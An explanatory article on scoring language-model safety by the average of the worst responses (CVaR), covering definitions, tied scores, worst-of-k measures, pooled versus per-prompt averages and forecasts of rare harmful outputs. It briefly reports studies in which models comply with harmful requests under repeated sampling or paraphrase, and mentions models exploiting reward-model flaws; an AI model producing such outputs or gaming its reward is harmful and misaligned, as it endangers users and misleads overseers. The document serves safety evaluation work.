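# Scoring Language-Model Safety by the Average of the Worst Responses

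## What the average of the worst responses measures

The tail average of a language model's safety scores is the mean score of its worst responses, such as the worst 10%, 1%, or 0.01%. The measure comes from finance and statistics, where its most common names are conditional value at risk (CVaR) and expected shortfall. Researchers who test and train language models have begun to report it alongside the ordinary mean because the failures that worry them most are rare, and one very harmful response barely changes the mean of thousands of mostly harmless ones.

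In an evaluation of this kind, the evaluator gives the model a set of prompts and samples one or more responses to each. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce nine harmless responses and then a vile one. A second program gives each response a numerical score. This program is often a reward model, trained on human choices between pairs of responses to give the preferred one the higher score. It may also be a classifier that estimates how toxic a text is, or another language model acting as a judge. The responses to all the prompts, including repeated samples, form the pool, and evaluators usually report the pool's mean score. Below, a higher score always means a safer response, so measures of harm or toxicity appear with their sign reversed.

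Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) used a fairly typical set-up in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. In one experiment, they sampled five responses to each of 10,000 prompts from a model with 135 million parameters, 50,000 responses in all. Their reward model's scores ran from about −7 to 7, with the vast majority between −5 and 5. After reading samples, they judged that most responses scoring below −5 were egregiously bad.

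A reward model's scores are in units specific to that model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training recipe, in which only the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. Adding 3 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A tail average of −6 therefore means little unless it is compared with another number from the same reward model.

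Scoring a response and summarising the scores are separate choices. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses "loss" for the number attached to a single response and "risk" for any summary of the whole distribution, whether a mean, a median or a tail average. An evaluator who switches from the mean to the tail average keeps the same prompts, responses and scorer, and changes only the summary.

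### What a mean can conceal

Two hypothetical models each give 1,000 responses. Model A has 990 responses that score 2 and ten that score −6. All of model B's responses score 1.92. The means are equal, since (990 × 2 − 10 × 6) / 1,000 = 1.92, but the average of the worst 1% (ten responses) is −6 for model A and 1.92 for model B.

Ordinary responses offset the failures in A's mean. Each failure is 7.92 below the mean, and 99 ordinary responses, each 0.08 above it, make up the difference. Chaudhary and colleagues raise this objection to safety training that limits only a model's expected harmfulness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the point that very safe responses can offset harmful ones. This is an odd way to account for harm, because the person who received the bad response gains nothing from 99 slightly better ones that went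 to other people.

A mean can also lose a real change in the noise. Suppose A's ordinary responses do not all score exactly 2 but scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose a round of training turns five of the ten failures into ordinary responses. The mean rises by 0.04. But the scatter alone gives the difference between two such means, each over 1,000 fresh responses, a standard error of about 0.045, so an evaluator could not tell the improvement from luck. The worst-1% average goes from −6 to roughly −3.4. (It has sampling noise of its own, of course, since it rests on ten responses and not on 1,000.)

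The rarer a failure is, the less it lowers the mean score. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. Over a billion queries, it would happen about a thousand times. If each failure scored eight points below an ordinary response, together they would lower the mean by only 0.000008.

They also built a small example in which bad outputs became rarer while the mean reward stayed nearly the same. They trained DistilGPT2, a small and old language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). With outputs that short, they could calculate, without sampling, the total probability that the model would produce a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly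 at all. Their own method, which searches for low-scoring outputs and reduces their probability, brought it much lower. The average reward over 500 samples was nearly identical for every method. This is a toy experiment, and it measured the probability of a bad output rather than a tail average, but it shows that the problem can occur in a trained model.

### The definition

The definition uses a cut-off, α, which is the fraction of lowest-scoring responses to average. It also uses the quantile at α, which is the smallest score *s* such that at least a fraction α of the responses in the pool score *s* or less. In a pool of 1,000 responses with no two scores alike, the quantile at 1% is the tenth-lowest score.

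The tail average is the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α. Writing q(u) for the quantile at u, and T(α) for the tail average:

T(α) = (1/α) ∫₀ᵅ q(u) du

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, call this quantity the "tail mean" and prove that the integral gives the average of the worst cases whatever the shape of the distribution. A finite pool of n responses shows why. Its quantiles, plotted against u, form a staircase. Each step is 1/n wide and as high as one response's score, with the lowest score first. The area under the staircase from 0 to α adds up the lowest scores, and dividing by α turns the sum into an average. At α = 100%, the area includes every step, so the tail average is the mean.

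By hand, then: sort the scores, take the lowest αn of them, and average. The number αn is the tail count. It need not be whole, and when it isn't, the response on the boundary counts in part. Suppose ten responses score

−5, −3, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4

and α is 25%. The tail count is 2.5, so the tail average uses the two lowest scores and half of the third:

(−5 − 3 + ½ × −1) / 2.5 = −3.4

The mean of all ten responses is 0.4. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) does the same calculation for an investor with six equally likely losses and a tail of five-twelfths, which again covers two and a half cases. The weights are two-fifths, two-fifths and one-fifth, as for the ten responses. In a large pool, the fractional response hardly affects the average. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) rounds the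 number of tail cases, αn, down to a whole number when estimating the figure from a large sample.

### Why tied scores need care

A widely used shorter definition is the mean of all scores at or below the quantile. Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both define the measure this way. The definition is correct for a continuous distribution, where no single score has any probability of its own. With ties it can be badly wrong, because the scores at or below the quantile may include far more than a fraction α of the responses.

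The extreme case is a classifier that scores safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0. If four responses in a pool of 1,000 are unsafe and α is 1%, the quantile is 1, because only 0.4% of the pool scores 0. Every response is at or below 1, so the short definition averages all of them and gives the ordinary mean, 0.996. But the ten worst responses are four 0s and six 1s, so the tail average is 0.6.

A reward model that gives scores to many decimal places will seldom produce ties, and there the short definition does little damage. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 will produce them by the hundred. The repair in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* is to subtract the surplus:

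T(α) = (1/α) × [ S + q(α) × (α − P) ]

Here P is the share of responses at or below the quantile, and S is the sum of their scores divided by the size of the whole pool. For the classifier, P is 1 and S is 0.996, so the formula gives (0.996 + 0.01 − 1) / 0.01 = 0.6.

Another expression avoids sorting altogether. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found that the measure is the solution of a small optimisation problem. They wrote it for losses; for scores it becomes

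T(α) = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (1/α) × [mean of max(t − score, 0)]

The maximizing threshold is the quantile, or one of a range of values if the quantile is ambiguous. With the ten responses above, t = −1 gives shortfalls of 4 and 2 for the two lowest scores and zero for the rest. The mean shortfall over the pool is 0.6, so the result is −1 − 0.6/0.25 = −3.4, as before. Ties need no special treatment. Liu and colleagues train with this version, so the looser definition earlier in their paper does not affect their method.

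### From bank losses to chatbot responses

By the late 1990s, banks and their regulators had largely settled on value at risk to measure risk. It is a quantile, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only, say, 5% of the time. Two portfolios can have the same value at risk and very different losses beyond it. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche describe value at risk as the answer to a strange question, which is what the minimum loss is in the worst 5% of cases. They thought it more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases, which is the tail average with its sign reversed.

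Their second complaint was that value at risk can rate a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts, which makes diversification look like a mistake. Expected shortfall never does this. The first complaint applies fully to language models, but the second has little bearing on them because safety evaluators do not usually add one model's scores to another's.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's optimisation formula let an investor look for the portfolio with the smallest tail loss, in many cases by ordinary linear programming. For simplicity, they assumed that losses had a continuous distribution. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete distributions and finite samples, such as a pool of scored responses.

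Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the measure next. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts through an episode and collects a return, and the standard aim is to maximise the expected return. Risk-sensitive versions instead maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Chaudhary and colleagues trace their method to such work by Tamar and colleagues in 2015 and Greenberg and colleagues in 2022, most of it on problems far smaller than a language model. Applying the measure to language models only requires treating each response as an episode and its final score as the return.

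Researchers first used the measure for evaluation. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, ranked models by comparing their tail averages at every cut-off. Zollo and colleagues used the measure to choose among instructions for a chatbot, keeping only those for which they could bound the toxicity of the worst responses. Chaudhary's group then used it in risk-averse training, which fine-tunes a model to raise the scores of its worst responses as well as the mean. More recently, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made it the main statistic in a comparison of eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts.

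The notation for CVaR is inconsistent because it draws on both finance and reinforcement learning. People in finance tend to work with losses and name the level by the share of the distribution they leave out, so "95" means the worst 5%. People in reinforcement learning work with rewards and name the share they keep, so CVaR at 0.01 covers the worst 1%.

| Work | Notation | A high number means | Equivalent tail average |
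|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β-CVaR, usually with β = 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 | a large loss | α = 1 − β, sign reversed |
| Acerbi and Tasche | expected shortfall at α | a large loss | same α, sign reversed |
| Nitsure and colleagues | TVAR (tail value at risk) at p | a better response | α = p, same sign |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | CVaR at α | a better response | identical |
| Zhao and colleagues | CVaR, the worst α% of outputs | a better response | same percentage, same sign |
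| Abhishek and colleagues | CVaR95 | more harm | α = 5%, sign reversed |

Abhishek and colleagues report mean harm of 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with CVaR95 of 3.50 and 3.78. Reversing the signs converts these to safety scores, with means of −0.46 and −0.45 and tail averages at α = 5% of −3.50 and −3.78. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores slightly better on the mean and worse on the tail, though the tail gap is much smaller than the one between models A and B.

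## Choosing between a tail average and other measures of rare failure

The tail average is one of several measures of rare failure, and the choice of measure can change which of two models ranks as safer. Two more hypothetical models, C and D, each produce 1,000 responses, of which 990 score 2. C's other ten all score −5.1, while D has five at −7 and five at −4.9. The evaluator counts any score below −5 as a failure. Zhao and colleagues found that most responses were egregiously bad at roughly that threshold.

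| Measure | What it gives | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| Failure rate | share of responses below −5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Quantile at 1% | score of the tenth-worst response | −5.1 | −4.9 |
| Tail average at 1% | average score of the ten worst | −5.1 | −5.95 |
| Single worst response | lowest score in the pool | −5.1 | −7 |
| Expected worst of 199 | average lowest score in 199 random draws | −4.1 | −5.3 |

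C looks worse by the failure rate and the quantile, and D looks worse by the other measures. Both rankings are valid because C fails twice as often, but D's failures are more severe.

### Failure rates and quantiles

A failure rate and a quantile both come from the cumulative distribution of scores. The evaluator either fixes a score and finds the share of responses below it, which is the failure rate, or fixes the share and finds the score, which is the quantile. Neither depends on how far below that score the worst responses fall. If the scores of D's five worst responses dropped from −7 to −70, both numbers would not change.

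This insensitivity is sometimes an advantage. A reward model may be good at distinguishing bad responses from acceptable ones but poor at distinguishing bad from terrible, and a failure rate depends only on the first distinction. A failure rate is also easy to explain, since people who have never seen the reward model can understand "one response in 200". But it can depend heavily on the threshold. Moving the threshold from −5 to −4.8 doubles D's failure rate without any change in D.

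The tail average is never higher than the quantile at the same α. So if the worst 1% of responses average above the failure threshold, fewer than 1% of responses can be failures. (The reverse doesn't hold, as a few dreadful responses can drag the average under the threshold.)

A limit on the mean can hide rare failures, so Entesari and Fazlyab limit a failure rate instead in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026). They measure how much fine-tuning raises a model's loss on each safety example, and they cap the share of examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold. In their main experiments, they aim to keep that share to at most 5%, with a threshold of 0.1.

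Gradient-based training cannot use a count of failures, because the count jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that rises from 0 at zero worsening to 1 at the threshold and keeps rising beyond it. Putting the ramp into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that it limits the tail average, so the worst 5% of examples worsen by no more than 0.1 on average. This guarantee is stronger than the original limit on the failure rate.

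### The expected worst of k samples

Another approach is to draw k responses, keep the worst score, and average it over many repetitions. Both this measure and the tail average are weighted averages of quantiles. The tail average gives equal weight to quantiles up to α and none to the rest. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) covers this family of measures. If one model is at least as good as another at every quantile, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, no measure in the family will rank it lower.

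To find the weights for the worst of k, give each response a position u between 0 and 1 according to its rank in the pool, with the worst at 0. A random draw is equally likely to land at any position. All k independent draws land above u with probability (1 − u)^k, so the lowest of them has density k(1 − u)^(k−1) at u. Writing W(k) for the expected worst of k:

W(k) = ∫₀¹ k(1 − u)^(k−1) q(u) du

In finance, the same measure is called MINVAR. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (2023) gives an equivalent formula for it.

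The lowest of k draws has an average position of 1/(k + 1), and the responses in a tail average have an average position of α/2. Setting these equal gives

k = 2/α − 1

A tail average at 1% therefore resembles the expected worst of 199 draws, and one at 10% resembles the expected worst of 19. In the earlier example with ten scores, α = 25% corresponds to k = 7. The tail average there was −3.4, and the expected worst of seven draws with replacement is −3.5.

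The match is only approximate because the two measures weight responses differently. With k = 199, the expected worst puts half its weight on the worst 0.35% of responses and about 14% on responses outside the worst 1%. That 14% comes from the times when the 199 draws miss every failure, which is why C's expected worst of 199 is −4.1 even though its ten failures all score −5.1.

### Worst-of-k in use

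The worst-of-n measure was already in use for language models in 2020. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had models write 25 continuations of each, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. It reported the expected maximum toxicity over the 25 continuations, which is a worst-of-25 score with the sign reversed, and the probability that at least one continuation reached a toxicity of 0.5. On non-toxic openings, GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity was 0.52, and the probability of at least one continuation reaching 0.5 was 50%.

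The maximum was meant to capture how bad the worst output would be, and the probability was meant to capture how often toxicity occurred. In practice, the two measures ranked the five tested models in the same order. This is not very surprising, because the classifier's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic. A maximum of 0.9 means the classifier was confident that the text was toxic, but it doesn't measure how severe the toxicity was.

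Worst-of-k figures can also mislead when k differs between methods. One detoxification method, PPLM, was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt for it. It had the lowest expected maximum on toxic openings, 0.52 against 0.57 for the runner-up. But the maximum of ten draws is lower on average than the maximum of 25 from the same model, so some of PPLM's lead may come from the smaller sample.

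OpenAI used worst-of-k in medicine in 2025 with HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). OpenAI put the same question to each model 16 times, and TechRound reported that the worst answer could score a third below the average. By the formula above, worst-of-16 corresponds to a tail average over about the worst 12% of responses, so it does not measure very rare failure.

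Other medical evaluators soon copied the test. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, had six models answer 60 clinical cases ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B scored about two-thirds lower on the worst of ten answers than on a single answer. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored about a third lower and came first. These results call for some caution because several of the authors work for the company that makes MedGPT, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models tested, also graded the answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies the same procedure to 74 dental cases.

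All these evaluators take the worst of k responses to one prompt and then average over prompts, whereas the formula for W(k) assumes k independent draws from the whole pool. The two methods can give very different results. When answers are either right or wrong, the worst of k is right only if all k are, a measure known as pass^k in medical benchmarks such as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026). In *CARM* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model solved 70% of a set of competition mathematics problems on a single try. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have got 16 out of 16 right about 0.4% of the time. It actually did so 44% of the time, because it solved some problems almost every time and others almost never.

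The same thing happens with safety scores. Suppose a model gives ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and ten of the 1,000 responses are equally bad failures. The tail average at 1% is the same however the failures are spread across prompts. But the average worst-of-10 score drops ten times as much if the failures are on ten different prompts as it does if they are all on one.

*Optimal transport and risk measurement for order statistics* (2026) proves that the expected score of the worst of k responses is never lower than the tail average at α = 1/k, however the responses depend on one another. If a pool of responses is split into groups of k, the worst responses from each group make up 1/k of the pool, so their average can't be lower than that of the lowest-scoring 1/k. For example, the expected worst of 25 is at least as high as the average of the worst 4%.

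### The risk from the worst query

None of these measures goes beyond the responses that the evaluator has sampled. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the evaluation. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. This can be positive for a prompt that has never yet produced a failure. For a deployment of n prompts, they forecast:

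- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a threshold, such as 50%
- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These measures can differ widely. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

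The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the number of prompts in the deployment.

For the main test, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor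 of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

Behaviour frequency was easier to forecast. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the bell curve. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20. Errors of 6 to 20 times are large, but they may be tolerable when the alternative is an evaluation that finds no failures and so gives no estimate.

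Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which the researchers could calculate without sampling, but a model can give the same help in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

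Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimated the probability that a model gives a response that a judge model would call harmful. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. It complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request and with more beyond that, so changing the number of samples can reverse a ranking.

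They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A worst-query risk therefore depends heavily on which phrasings the evaluator included. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One cause they identify is a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment but not in the evaluation, which a line fitted to the evaluation scores cannot account for.

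Worst-query risk measures how often the worst prompt produces a failure, not how severe the failure is. In that respect it is closer to a failure rate than to a tail average.

### When a tail average is the wrong choice

If the scorer only labels responses safe (1) or unsafe (0), a tail average adds nothing to the failure rate. Writing f for the failure rate:

T(α) = 1 − f/α when f is below α, and 0 otherwise

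At α = 1%, failure rates of 0.2% and 0.4% give tail averages of 0.8 and 0.6. Failure rates of 2% and 20% both give 0, so the tail average does not distinguish between them. The failure rate is simpler and never saturates in this way.

The problem extends to graded scores with a ceiling. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the share of results below the top score is smaller than α, the mean fully determines the tail average. In one of the paper's examples, 4% of results score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The worst 10% leave out some of the imperfect results and average 0.3. At α = 20%, the tail includes every imperfect result, and its average is 1 − (1 − mean)/0.2, or 0.6. If a judge gives full marks to 95% of responses, the average of the worst 10% adds no information to the mean.

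A tail average is also a poor guide where a single failure is intolerable, as with usable instructions for a biological weapon. In a pool of 100,000 responses, the worst 1% is 1,000 responses. If 999 of them score −3 and one scores −7, the tail average is −3.004. The lowest score would reveal the problem, but it tends to fall as the pool grows, so it can be compared fairly only between pools of equal size. The aggregate risk over the expected number of queries is more useful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts the relevant probabilities as low as one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical. Evaluators can also search for prompts that cause the failure, though Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others.

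### What to report together

Most evaluations with graded scores should report the mean, the failure rate and the tail average. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) recommends something similar after testing models on data-extraction tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy and test reliability rather than safety. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal means, 0.930 and 0.924. GPT-5 failed less often, scoring below 0.9 in 28% of its runs compared with 40% for Haiku. But the worst 20% of runs averaged 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for Haiku. GPT-5 scored zero at least once, while Haiku never fell far below 0.9.

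Each model had only 50 runs, so each tail average is based on ten. One of GPT-5's tail runs scored zero, and the other nine average 0.80, the same as Haiku's. The whole difference between the two tail averages comes from that one run, which a reader couldn't tell from the averages alone. Evaluators should therefore report the tail count, α and the failure threshold alongside the tail average.

The failure rate also helps explain a change in the tail average. When failures are rarer than α, the tail average can fall because failures have become more frequent or more severe, and a steady failure rate suggests they have become more severe. When failures are more common than α, the tail contains only failures, and its average shows only how bad the worst of them are.

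## Deciding which responses to pool

"The worst 1% of responses" has a definite meaning only once the evaluator has chosen a pool of responses. A language model doesn't determine the pool, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to any prompt. The evaluator decides which prompts to use, how many responses to sample for each, how to sample them, and which score to record. Two careful evaluators can choose differently and get very different tail averages for the same model.

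### Sampling settings and scores

A language model writes one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses each one. At temperature 1, sampling follows the model's probabilities. A lower temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token.

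Suppose the first token of a response determines whether the model complies with a harmful request, and the chance of complying is 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the chance is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²), or about one in 10,000. At temperature 0 the model never complies. A related setting, top-p, limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Liu and colleagues set top-p to 0.9 during training, and at that setting this model would never comply, even at temperature 1.

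Lower temperatures don't always make a model look safer, though. If the chance of complying is 60% at temperature 1, it rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0. An evaluator testing a deployed product should use that product's settings. Testing only greedy responses would miss many of the failures that Angell and colleagues found by repeated sampling.

A limit on response length also changes what can enter the pool. To save compute, Zhao and colleagues cut responses off at 20 tokens in one experiment and 100 in another. One of their 20-token responses, to a prompt about stealing cryptocurrency, ends at the word "but", so it is unclear whether the model would have gone on to help.

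If the model has been through fine-tuning, there are also two candidates for the score itself. Training often maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, which keeps the text fluent and makes flaws in the reward model harder to exploit. For a single response:

penalised score = reward − c × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the original model)

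The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues used c = 2 in their larger experiment. With c = 2, a harmful response with a reward of −7 that training has made 100 times rarer gets a penalised score of −7 + 2 × 4.6 = 2.2. A harmless refusal with a reward of 3 that training has made 100 times more common gets 3 − 2 × 4.6 = −6.2. The worst responses in the pool could therefore include the refusal but would not include the harmful response.

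Safety evaluators should therefore use the raw reward. Liu and colleagues evaluate with it, although they train on the penalised score. Zhao and colleagues are less clear. They define their tail average in terms of reward, but their plot captions refer to "return", their name for the penalised score.

### Pooled and per-prompt tail averages

When there are many prompts, researchers use the name CVaR for two different measures. The pooled tail average is the mean of the worst α of the responses to all prompts combined. The per-prompt tail average takes the mean of the worst α of the responses to each prompt, then averages these means over prompts.

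Take 100 prompts, of which 99 always get responses that score 2. The other gets a response that scores −6 half the time and 2 the rest of the time. At α = 1%, the two calculations are:

- *Per-prompt:* the worst 1% of responses to the bad prompt all score −6, and every other prompt contributes 2, so the result is (99 × 2 − 6) / 100 = 1.92.
- *Pooled:* responses scoring −6 are 0.5% of the pool, so they fill half of the worst 1%. The other half scores 2, and the result is (−6 + 2) / 2 = −2.

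The gap depends on how often the bad prompt fails, and on whether other prompts fail too:

| Failures (score −6; all other responses score 2) | Mean | Per-prompt, α = 1% | Pooled, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in 100 fails 1% of the time | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| One prompt in 100 fails 10% of the time | 1.99 | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| One prompt in 100 fails half the time | 1.96 | 1.92 | −2 |
| One prompt in 100 always fails | 1.92 | 1.92 | −6 |
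| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1.92 | −6 | −6 |

The per-prompt version gives the same figure for a prompt that fails once in 100 tries and one that fails every time. It differs from the mean only when responses to the same prompt vary, so at temperature 0, where each prompt has just one response, it equals the mean at every cut-off.

The pooled figure is never higher than the per-prompt figure, for the same reason that the expected worst of k is never lower than the tail average at 1/k. If every prompt has the same number of responses, both figures are averages over equally many responses. The pooled figure averages the lowest-scoring responses across all prompts, while the per-prompt figure must include the same number from each prompt.

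In Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, the pooled version uses one threshold for all prompts, whereas the per-prompt version uses the best threshold for each. The two versions are therefore equal only if a single threshold is best for every prompt, which is unlikely when some prompts are much harder than others.

Recent papers differ on whether to pool responses. Zhao and colleagues pool them, averaging the worst 0.01% of 50,000 responses (five responses) in their smaller experiment. In the larger one, they sample four responses to each of 2,500 prompts and average the worst 0.3% of the 10,000 (30 responses). Liu and colleagues average separately for each prompt. They sample 64 responses to each evaluation prompt and average the lowest α × 64, rounded up, so α = 20% means the worst 13.

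Liu and colleagues also describe the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues as per-prompt, but its algorithm is much closer to pooling. It samples a batch of prompts, generates one response to each, and keeps the lowest-scoring responses in the whole batch.

For their evaluation, Chaudhary and colleagues use "tail" in a third sense. They score each prompt, select the lowest-scoring ones, and report the average score of the model's responses to them. In a task where the model had to finish movie reviews on a positive note, the tail was every prompt, out of a sample of 5,000, with a sentiment score of −2.5 or below. Their risk-averse model averaged −0.44 on these prompts, compared with −1.16 for standard reinforcement learning. Because the average covers only hard prompts, a very bad response to a mild prompt would not affect it.

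The two versions also need different numbers of samples. A pooled tail average can work with a single response per prompt, since each response is still a random draw from the same mix. If an evaluator samples some prompts more often than others, the calculation needs weights to keep those prompts from counting for more. A per-prompt tail average needs many responses to each prompt. With only five, the best available stand-in for the worst 1% is the lowest of the five, which by the earlier formula is closer to an average of the worst third. Even 64 responses per prompt can't isolate anything smaller than the worst 1.6%.

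The one good argument for the per-prompt version is that scores may not be comparable across prompts. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its training doesn't ensure that −3 on a question about recipes is as bad as −3 on a question about weapons. Pooling assumes that it is, while the per-prompt version at least selects its worst responses without comparing scores across prompts. Even so, the pooled version is probably the better default for safety, because an evaluator would want to find a prompt that fails every time.

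### The mean of the worst-off subgroup

The pooled tail average is also the lowest mean score of any subgroup that makes up at least α of the pool. The mean of any such subgroup is no lower than the mean of its own αn lowest-scoring responses. That mean is no lower than the mean of the αn lowest-scoring responses in the whole pool, which is the tail average. The worst α of the pool is one such subgroup, and its mean equals the tail average.

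The same result holds if responses become more or less common instead of simply being in or out of a subgroup. Give response i a weight wᵢ, where a weight of 3 means that it becomes three times as common:

T(α) = the lowest value of (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / n, over weights between 0 and 1/α that average 1

Here sᵢ is the score of response i. The lowest value comes from giving the worst fraction α of responses the maximum weight, 1/α, and the rest zero. So if people use the model differently, but no response becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in the pool, the mean score can't fall below the tail average. At α = 1%, this holds as long as no response becomes more than 100 times as common.

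This is useful because evaluators seldom know who will use a model. Suppose teenagers account for 3% of a pool drawn from real conversations, and the model later becomes popular in schools. If teenagers keep asking the same kinds of questions, their mean score will be no lower than the tail average at 3%, apart from sampling error. This holds even if the evaluator doesn't know which responses were theirs. In the example with 100 prompts, the pooled figure of −2 is the average score for someone who asks only the bad prompt. The per-prompt figure of 1.92 doesn't set a lower limit on a group's average in this way.

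The guarantee can be very pessimistic because users choose their prompts but don't control which responses they get. In the last row of the table, where every prompt fails 1% of the time, the pooled tail average is −6, but any group of users would average 1.92 in the long run, whatever they asked. To find the worst mean for any group of prompts, an evaluator can calculate the mean score for each prompt and average the lowest α of those means. The result is never lower than the pooled tail average, because the responses to a group of prompts are a subgroup of the pool.

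*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of distinction into a training method. A model learns by competing against an opponent to give the preferred response, and the method allows a separate risk measure for each of four sources of variation: the prompts, the sampled responses, groups such as annotators or types of harm, and the opponent. An ordinary mean can replace any of these measures. In an evaluation, a tail average over prompts with a mean over responses would address changes in who uses the model. The per-prompt version would take a tail average over each prompt's responses, then a mean over prompts.

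A tail average at 1% allows for a kind of prompt becoming up to 100 times as common as it was in the pool. It doesn't cover prompts that are missing from the pool, such as a new jailbreak or requests in a language that the evaluator left out, because their weight is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 100. A familiar request in new words can also behave like a new prompt, as some of the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested did. The guarantee also fails if a rare kind of prompt becomes more than 100 times as common. For example, growing from 0.1% of the pool to 20% of real use is a 200-fold increase.

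### The prompt mix

Adding easy prompts raises a pooled tail average even when the model hasn't changed. In the example with one prompt that fails half the time, suppose the evaluator adds 100 prompts whose responses always score 2. Failures fall from 0.5% of the pool to 0.25%, and the tail average at 1% rises from −2 to 0. With 900 extra prompts, it rises to 1.6. The mean rises only from 1.96 to 1.98 with 100 extra prompts and to just under 2 with 900.

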